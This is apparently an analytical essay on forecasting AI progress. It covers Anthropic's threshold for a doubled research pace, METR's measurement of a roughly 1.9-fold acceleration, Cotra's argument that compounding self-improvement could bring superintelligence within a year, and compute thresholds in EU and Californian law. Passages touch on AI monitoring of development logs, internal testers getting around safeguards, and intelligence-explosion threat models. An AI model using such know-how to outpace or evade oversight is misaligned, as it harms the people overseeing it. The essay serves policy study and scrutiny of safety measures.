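Most of these forecasts start with what AI can do and how fast it is improving. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that this approach works for tasks AI can already do at some basic level, but badly underestimates progress on tasks it cannot yet do. There is no useful trend for such tasks, so people tend to imagine future AI as a cheaper and better version of present AI.

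One of Erdil's examples is an influential 2013 paper by the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who thought that computers could only do tasks for which programmers could write explicit rules. Another is AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do. It left out programming, mathematics and image generation, all among the best-known uses of AI by 2025.

Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu assumed that language models could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that 23% of these would be worth automating, and that automation would cut their costs by 15%. A 15% cost reduction raises productivity by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%, so the total gain is roughly

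0.20 × 0.23 × 0.176 = 0.8%.

The first two numbers describe the technology of the early 2020s. If they rose to 60% and 80%, the gain would be 8.4%, about ten times as large. Erdil objects that a ten-year forecast should allow for such changes.

Erdil's alternative is to estimate how hard a task is from what the human brain needs to do it. On this basis, about 10^24 operations should be enough to train a network to human level, and AI companies passed that point around 2023. They still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with at most 10^45 operations, and humanity has used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 so far. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance of finding such an algorithm by 2030 is 16% to 20%. Erdil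 first halves this to allow for errors in the model, then raises it by an unspecified amount because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

This avoids relying on present abilities, but the assumption of equal likelihood is based on little except ignorance. Bio Anchors also started from biology, and its date was much too late, mainly because it used one wrong growth rate. The recent record supports Erdil's criticism of extrapolation more than the alternative. People who extrapolated scores a year ahead often did well, but their worst misses included research mathematics, which AI could barely do in 2024. Erdil had suggested that scientific reasoning might be easier to automate than perception and movement, because evolution has had less time to optimise it.

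In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that capabilities will probably keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI could be as transformative as electricity or the internet and still be a normal technology in this sense.

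Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test in trials. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from ten years to 7.3. If AI makes discovery a thousand times as fast, the total is still just over seven. Capability could keep growing exponentially with almost no further effect on the date of approval. Halving the length of trials would save another 3.5 years, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to study how institutions could test drugs faster, for instance with computer simulations.

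The strongest evidence against slow adoption is revenue, which grew faster than even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected. According to Todd, AI also assisted with 5.7% of work by the end of 2025, while most of the institute's panel had expected 4%. But customers can pay for AI long before they reorganise their work around it, and its effect on GDP and employment remains small. Patel said that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception.

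The disagreement also concerns AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. If that gap persists, time horizons could keep doubling every few months without AI becoming the superhuman researcher that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

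## Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of progress

Whether AI already speeds up AI research is a practical question for Anthropic, because part of its safety policy depends on the answer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the version in force since 8 July 2026, there are two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that

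observed or expected rate of progress ≥ 2 × earlier rate.

The earlier rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it achieved without such help over at least three model generations, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

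In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means 81-fold growth a year, not 18-fold, because two years of ninefold growth happen in one. The doubling time falls from 3.8 months to 1.9. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out problems with the wording. The policy now includes a warning that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

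Anthropic does not have to stop if the threshold is met. It plans to carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, have AI check the logs, and systematically assess its models' alignment. It also wants its own testers to become better at getting around its safeguards than the outside testers it pays. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and has important redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an opinion.

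Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the delay would last only until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. The threshold therefore mainly requires Anthropic to explain itself to outsiders.

### A threshold on a rate

Most safety thresholds concern a level of ability. For example, the same policy has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Evaluators can test a single model for that ability. To find out whether the pace of progress has doubled, they need scores for several models, the models' dates and an agreed baseline.

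Steady exponential growth, however fast, never meets a threshold that requires the pace of progress to double. If effective compute grew 30-fold every year for a decade, models would pass one level of ability after another, but progress would never speed up by Anthropic's definition. Only a change to a faster exponential, or superexponential growth, can meet the threshold. The threshold is therefore useful alongside thresholds on levels of ability, but a poor substitute for them.

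A doubled pace also takes months to detect. Suppose a capability index normally rises by one point a month, and each score may be wrong by three points. After three months at twice the normal pace, the index is only three points above its old trend, which could easily be an error. After six months the gap is six points, which is harder to attribute to error, but by then the company has made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so at the doubled pace each report would have to cover twice as much progress.

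Anthropic can avoid some of this delay because the policy also counts an expected doubling, but outsiders then have to trust a forecast they cannot check until later.

### From the February report to the November filing

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists this evidence as internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

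METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations.

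Anthropic's next risk report came out in August and covered its models as of 15 July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

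METR was right about this. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so Anthropic could not have measured the distinction that "not yet" implied.

Anthropic also tested how well its models could substitute for its researchers, which is closer to a threshold for a level of capability than for a pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on this test, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Someone who compared only the two Claude Mythos models would have seen no progress.

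On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came 113 days after the date the August report covered. At METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days, that is long enough for the longest time horizon to double.

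Anthropic changed its public position at about the same time. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows a declaration on that basis, so Anthropic could make it without withdrawing its August statement.

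### METR's assessment

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR measured the acceleration from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

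Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, METR could use the day most Anthropic employees got access.

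The table gives the results and the yearly growth in effective compute that each would imply if the earlier rate had been ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example. The growth figures are based on the assumption that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Implied yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 65-fold |
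| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 | 27-fold to 470-fold |
| Range over alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 590-fold |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 22-fold |

METR's overall judgement of a roughly doubled pace, with a plausible range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold, applies only to well-specified tasks. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the team agreed with the central figure.

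Taken at face value, the main estimate and its interval imply roughly a 40% chance that the rate had at least doubled. But the interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

One of those assumptions is about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Suppose the index rose by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. If a point near the top of the scale represented only 70% as much progress as a point lower down, the true acceleration would be 1.33-fold, not 1.9-fold. Brinsa reports that METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 by varying this assumption, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar problem with task length, where equal steps on METR's chart were not equally hard. Anthropic's benchmarks are also approaching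 saturation, which makes the top of the scale especially uncertain.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Separately, a slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 could have made the baseline too low. The policy reduces this risk by requiring a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, not just the most recent one.

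A lasting change in speed can also be hard to distinguish from a single jump. Suppose the index normally gains 12 points a year, and one year a breakthrough adds another 6. Growth that year is 1.5 times the usual rate, although progress outside the breakthrough was no faster than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the scores of public models alone could be read as a jump at Claude Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged rate. The newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more likely. They also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

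### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The policy requires only that AI could plausibly account for much of a doubling. METR estimated AI's share of the current acceleration at perhaps 80%, though it called this highly uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role.

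The cause of the acceleration probably changed over the year. METR thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify behind Claude Mythos Preview to human research. If AI accounts for most of the acceleration in October 2026, its contribution must have grown quickly within a few months.

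The interviews did not settle how much of the speed-up came from AI, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Brinsa describes one researcher who said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

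METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the hidden measures agree with the published index, which gives about 1.9, or why METR settled on 80%.

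The redacted material may not contain a clear answer. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR was allowed to disclose where redactions mattered to its conclusions, and Anthropic had no control over METR's methods or judgement. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

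Anthropic could make the central claim easier to check without revealing how it trains its models. It could set each hidden measure to 100 in October 2025 and publish only the later values. Competitors would learn how much the measures had improved, but not their levels or the methods behind them. They would still learn something about Anthropic's pace, but METR has already published that.

### What staff say about their own productivity

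Anthropic's employees report much larger speed-ups than METR does. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *Wunan's Shortform* mentions an earlier Anthropic document that reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean above 3 for heavy users, though Wunan doubted that the numbers were accurate. When a mean is that far above the median, a few very high answers can account for much of it.

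The best reason for doubt is a randomised trial that METR published in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of 1.19/0.80, or about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, 12-fold would become 8-fold. There is no good reason to expect the same factor, since the tools, tasks and questions all differed. But the trial is better evidence that people misjudge their own speed-up than that Anthropic's speed-up is zero or negative.

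METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data from an attempt to update the result with newer AI tools. Software developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Neither result clearly shows that AI sped developers up, but both probably understate its effect. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some stayed out of the study and others held back tasks for which they especially wanted it. A trial that randomly withholds AI therefore loses the people and tasks that benefit most from it. This problem will get worse as AI improves, which is unfortunate because randomised trials are otherwise the best check on self-reports.

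Output is easier to count than productivity, but it is no easier to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Some of that code may be for experiments nobody would have bothered to run before. If people test their most promising ideas first, testing eight times as many will not produce eight times as many good ones.

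Even an accurate figure for individual tasks would have to be converted into a figure for the whole research process. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

With k at 12, the overall speed-up is 1.8-fold if AI affects half of the work, 3.8-fold if it affects 80% and 5.7-fold if it affects 90%. Staff who feel 12 times as fast on the tasks AI affects could therefore work at a company that makes progress only twice as fast.

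Similar reasoning applies to the amount of code, according to a discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa of METR. If coding took half of researchers' time and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase means at least one of these assumptions is wrong. For example, people may be writing more code per project, or AI may be speeding up the other work too. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about how to model this, so the code figure can't be used to estimate research speed precisely.

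### Cotra's argument about compounding

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that METR's estimate should lead us to expect a large productivity gain. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

She starts with effective compute. If only algorithms speed up, they have to more than double their pace to double its growth rate, because training compute contributes too. With a for the growth of training compute and b for that of algorithmic efficiency, both measured in doublings a year, algorithms must speed up by a factor

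m = (a + 2b)/b = 2 + a/b.

When compute and algorithms contribute equally, as in Anthropic's example, m is 3. With the fivefold growth in compute and sixfold gain from algorithms estimated earlier, m is 2.9. Cotra uses a range of about 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in a simple economic model where

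algorithmic progress ∝ √labour × √(computing power for experiments).

If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of AI progress would require research labour to increase by a factor of m², or 4-fold to 9-fold. Cotra raises this to about 10-fold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The close agreement Cotra notes between this and the 12-fold figure from the staff polls is weaker than it looks. With m at 2.5, the square root implies that labour must increase 6-fold. If labour mattered half as much as experiments, the figure would be 16-fold, and if it mattered twice as much, only 4-fold. Nobody knows the right exponent well enough to exclude these values, and the polls are too unreliable to show which is right.

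Her main concern is that the acceleration could compound, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. She argues that naively extrapolating this implies superintelligence within a year.

A simple illustration, not taken from Cotra's own model, shows how the time can become so short. Suppose AI capability, measured in effective compute, takes 12 months to double, then 6, then 3, and so on. The total time is

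12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

After the first doubling, the rest take 12 months in total. After the tenth, the rest take about 17 hours. As in the earlier example of shrinking doubling times, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

The result depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its capability doubles the research it does per month. If each doubling requires q times as much effort as the one before, it takes q/2 times as long.

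| q | First four doublings, in months | Total time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (research gets no harder) | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 months |
| 1.4 | 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 | 40 months |
| 1.8 | 12, 10.8, 9.7, 8.7 | 10 years |
| 2.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| 2.6 | 12, 15.6, 20.3, 26.4 | No limit |

The pattern of 12, 6 and 3 months therefore requires that new ideas never become harder to find. Growth is an ordinary exponential when q is 2 and keeps slowing down when q is higher, even though AI is still improving itself. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* presents evidence that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort needed to improve it has grown. That would put q in this table below 2, so growth would speed up, but the evidence does little to show whether this would take two years or ten.

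According to *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the time it takes to retrain models and the computing power that experiments require could also break the pattern, but neither is decisive. If a new generation could never take less than a month, the sequence would go 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and then 1 month each time. Growth would no longer become infinite, but 12 doublings a year would still be about 4,100-fold growth. A limit on training time would therefore slow superexponential growth to a very fast exponential rather than stop it.

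A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress more. In Cotra's model, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling labour on the same hardware raises the pace only 1.4-fold. If labour and experiments are poorer substitutes than she assumes, extra labour might eventually add almost nothing.

The illustration also assumes that AI does all the research, but people still make the most important contributions to model training at Anthropic, and their number cannot double every few weeks. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* points out that the AI 2027 scenario assumes coding agents will mature into research agents with a better understanding of experiments. If they don't, the rest of the research work will limit the gains from faster coding. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck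 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

Companies could also decide to slow down. On 12 September, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

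The strongest objection to the extrapolation is that it rests on so little data. METR measured one change in speed, from the old rate to about 1.9 times that rate. Compounding predicts further changes, but a single change is no evidence of how large they will be or how soon they will come. Häggström (2026) observes in *Crunch time is now more than ever* that Cotra acknowledges with the word "naively" that the extrapolation is oversimplified, but shares her alarm.

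Another assessment in 2027 would help show whether the acceleration is compounding. If it compounds as in the illustration, Anthropic's pace should soon be four times the old rate, and then eight. If the pace is still about twice the old rate, the change was probably a move from one exponential to a steeper one, as with the first reasoning models. By Cotra's reasoning, even keeping the pace at twice the old rate would require AI to help researchers more and more, because ideas get harder to find and the human workforce grows only as fast as before.

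### Earlier forecasts of acceleration

METR's finding surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario, which many readers had thought was too fast.

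Mowshowitz had already expected an acceleration of about this size, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying as much. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold acceleration when it released Claude Opus 5.5. The 2025 trial gave people a reason to discount a company's estimate of its own work, but those who did so seem to have discounted this one too much.

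In a small pilot study in 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median AI expert gave about a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave about 8%. The main estimate for Anthropic is now 1.9 times, which is more than halfway to three on a logarithmic scale, with over two years left. A forecaster who gave 8% in 2025 should probably give a good deal more now, although even a threefold acceleration would not on its own prove the 8% forecast wrong.

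How close progress is to a threefold acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that began in March 2024, and Ho and colleagues found that progress across the industry had roughly doubled in speed around April 2024. If Anthropic followed the same pattern, its models are now improving nearly four times as fast as before 2024 (about 1.9 × 2). AI can't have contributed much to the 2024 speedup, because the models of early 2024 were of limited use in research. A forecast of a threefold acceleration could therefore be judged right or wrong on the same data, depending on which years the question uses as the baseline and whether it requires AI to be the cause.

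## Compute thresholds in law and proposals to limit the pace

Anthropic's voluntary rule concerns a rate of progress, while laws on advanced AI mostly use a fixed threshold of training compute. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model. But the threshold stays fixed until someone changes it, while training runs grow and algorithms improve.

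### The European and Californian thresholds

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. A provider can dispute this, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

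The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the compute total, and calls the figure an "initial threshold". Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It can do this by delegated act, which is much quicker than passing a new law. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

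California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times as high. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

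California's Department of Technology must review these definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) therefore slightly overstates the requirement when it describes the definitions as updated annually.

The 10^26 figure appeared before the law, in President Biden's 2023 executive order requiring companies to report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. New York's RAISE Act also uses the figure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted frontier AI laws.

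### Two opposite errors

If the compute used for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, those runs will use ten times as much compute as a fixed threshold about 20 months after reaching it (12 × log 10 / log 4). By then, the law will cover many models well behind the best.

Improvements in algorithms cause the opposite error. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a capability that needs 10^25 operations today will need only about 1.7 × 10^24 a year from now, so a new model with that capability could fall below a 10^25 threshold and the law would not cover it.

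These errors call for opposite corrections. The table shows how far a threshold of 10^26 would have to rise to keep its distance from the largest training runs, or fall to keep covering the same level of capability.

| Years after the law | To keep pace with the largest runs | To keep covering the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
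| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of almost 14,000. The right one depends on the purpose of the law. The EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so its threshold should rise over time. If the law aims to cover every model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, at least until society is better protected against that danger. A model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 is more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, so covering more models is not necessarily a mistake, even if few of them are at the frontier.

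### How many models the thresholds cover

The number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was the first to pass it, in March 2023, and that more than 30 models had passed it by June 2025. In April 2025, the researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would pass 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would pass 10^26.

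The forecast has each year adding more models than the year before, but it still implies much slower exponential growth than the early count does. That count went from one model to 30 in 27 months, which means it doubled every five and a half months. At that rate there would be about 6,000 models by the end of 2028, though extrapolating from a count that starts at one tends to overestimate growth.

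Both the count and the forecast depend on outsiders' estimates of training compute. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which shows that such estimates can be too high. This matters more for the higher threshold, because several models that analysts placed just above 10^26 may be below it.

### Claude models below the Californian threshold

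As backslashN notes, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run, so it is roughly comparable with California's definition. Most Claude models released in 2026 are therefore not frontier models under SB 53, even though some advanced the frontier. Anthropic would not have to publish the report that the law requires for frontier models when it released the ones that fall outside the definition.

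Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the law if Vladimir Nesov is right that its largest models took more than 10^26 operations, and its revenue is far above $500 million. But a company that kept every training run slightly below 10^26 operations could sell models about as good as most of Claude's without having any of these duties.

Nesov's revised estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series is about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold but well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, though, a developer could match such a model while staying below the EU's threshold a little over 13 months later.

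Nesov also gives a hypothetical example in which Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and training methods that became available later in 2026 need only a third as much compute for the same result. A developer could then match the model with 10^26 operations, so better algorithms could bring even the largest models down towards the threshold. These figures are guesses about unpublished training runs, but they show how soon a threshold may stop covering the models that prompted it.

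Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, makes training compute even harder to count. A small model can gain much of a large one's ability this way while using little compute of its own. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Orrick's summary of the Californian definition does not mention this compute, so whether it counts there may be open to dispute.

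The disclosure also matters for international agreements. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish improvements in algorithms while inspectors monitored every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If much smaller clusters could train such a model, inspectors would have many more to find. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, which nobody has measured.

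### Alternatives to a fixed number

Regular revision would correct an outdated threshold if lawmakers agreed on whether to raise or lower it. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state agency set the compute figure from 2027, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. SB 53 leaves that decision to the legislature, so a recommended change takes effect only if lawmakers act on it.

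Federal law could delay such changes. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would, for three years, override state laws on the development of AI models. At the rates above, training runs would grow 64-fold in that time, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 216.

Lawmakers could avoid repeated votes by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that a threshold of one-tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, a fairly stable number. The main objection is that the law would stop covering some models that were as dangerous as before. Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest run. If they overestimated it fourfold, as Nesov may have done for Claude Opus 4, the threshold would be four times too high.

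A capability threshold would address the danger more directly, and the EU's compute figure is formally only a stand-in for one. But a capability threshold may apply too late, because, according to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may be better understood only after its release. Tests can also saturate, and the developer knows more about its model than the regulator does. Compute is a crude measure, but a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts.

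Several bills have included financial thresholds. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and SB 53 has a revenue test. In December 2026, Californian lawmakers introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of their compute that the biggest developers may use for frontier AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

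A spending test of this kind would cover a company that trains capable models cheaply but runs thousands of expensive experiments to learn how. But it would miss small companies and those that copy the leaders. If better algorithms made training six times more efficient each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today could be matched for about $170 million in a year and $28 million in two, even if chips got no cheaper. In *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

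Finally, rules can apply to expected progress. The EU already does this in a small way by requiring providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Anthropic's policy goes further and counts an expected doubling of the pace of progress. Lawmakers could similarly set a compute threshold for the date a law takes effect instead of the date they draft it. If the law takes effect two years after drafting, a threshold meant to cover what 10^26 operations can achieve today should be 2.8 × 10^24.

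The objection is that such a rule works badly if the forecast is wrong. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead of sixfold, that threshold is four times too low, and the law covers many models it was never meant to cover. The companies with the best information also have a reason to make predictions that would exempt them.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity

Most of these laws require companies to report and manage risks, not to stop at a certain point. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called on AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before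 passing each one.

They suggested measuring capability by perplexity. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had made the case for it eight days earlier. A language model reads a text it has not seen in training and gives a probability for each next token (a word or part of a word). If the actual tokens had probabilities p1, p2, …, pN, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N).

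Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1.

Researchers usually quote the logarithm, which here is ln 4, or about 1.39. This log-perplexity is the loss that developers track during pretraining. Pachocki (2026) published it for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and expected new transformative capabilities at values of about 0.68 to 0.70. Those values correspond to a perplexity of about 2, or a typical probability of 50% for the correct token. GPT-4o's log-perplexity of about 0.904 corresponds to 40%.

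In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed log-perplexity data for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on part of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one. Someone who had set a limit in 2025 by extrapolating the old trend would have expected far more time to prepare than the new rate allows.

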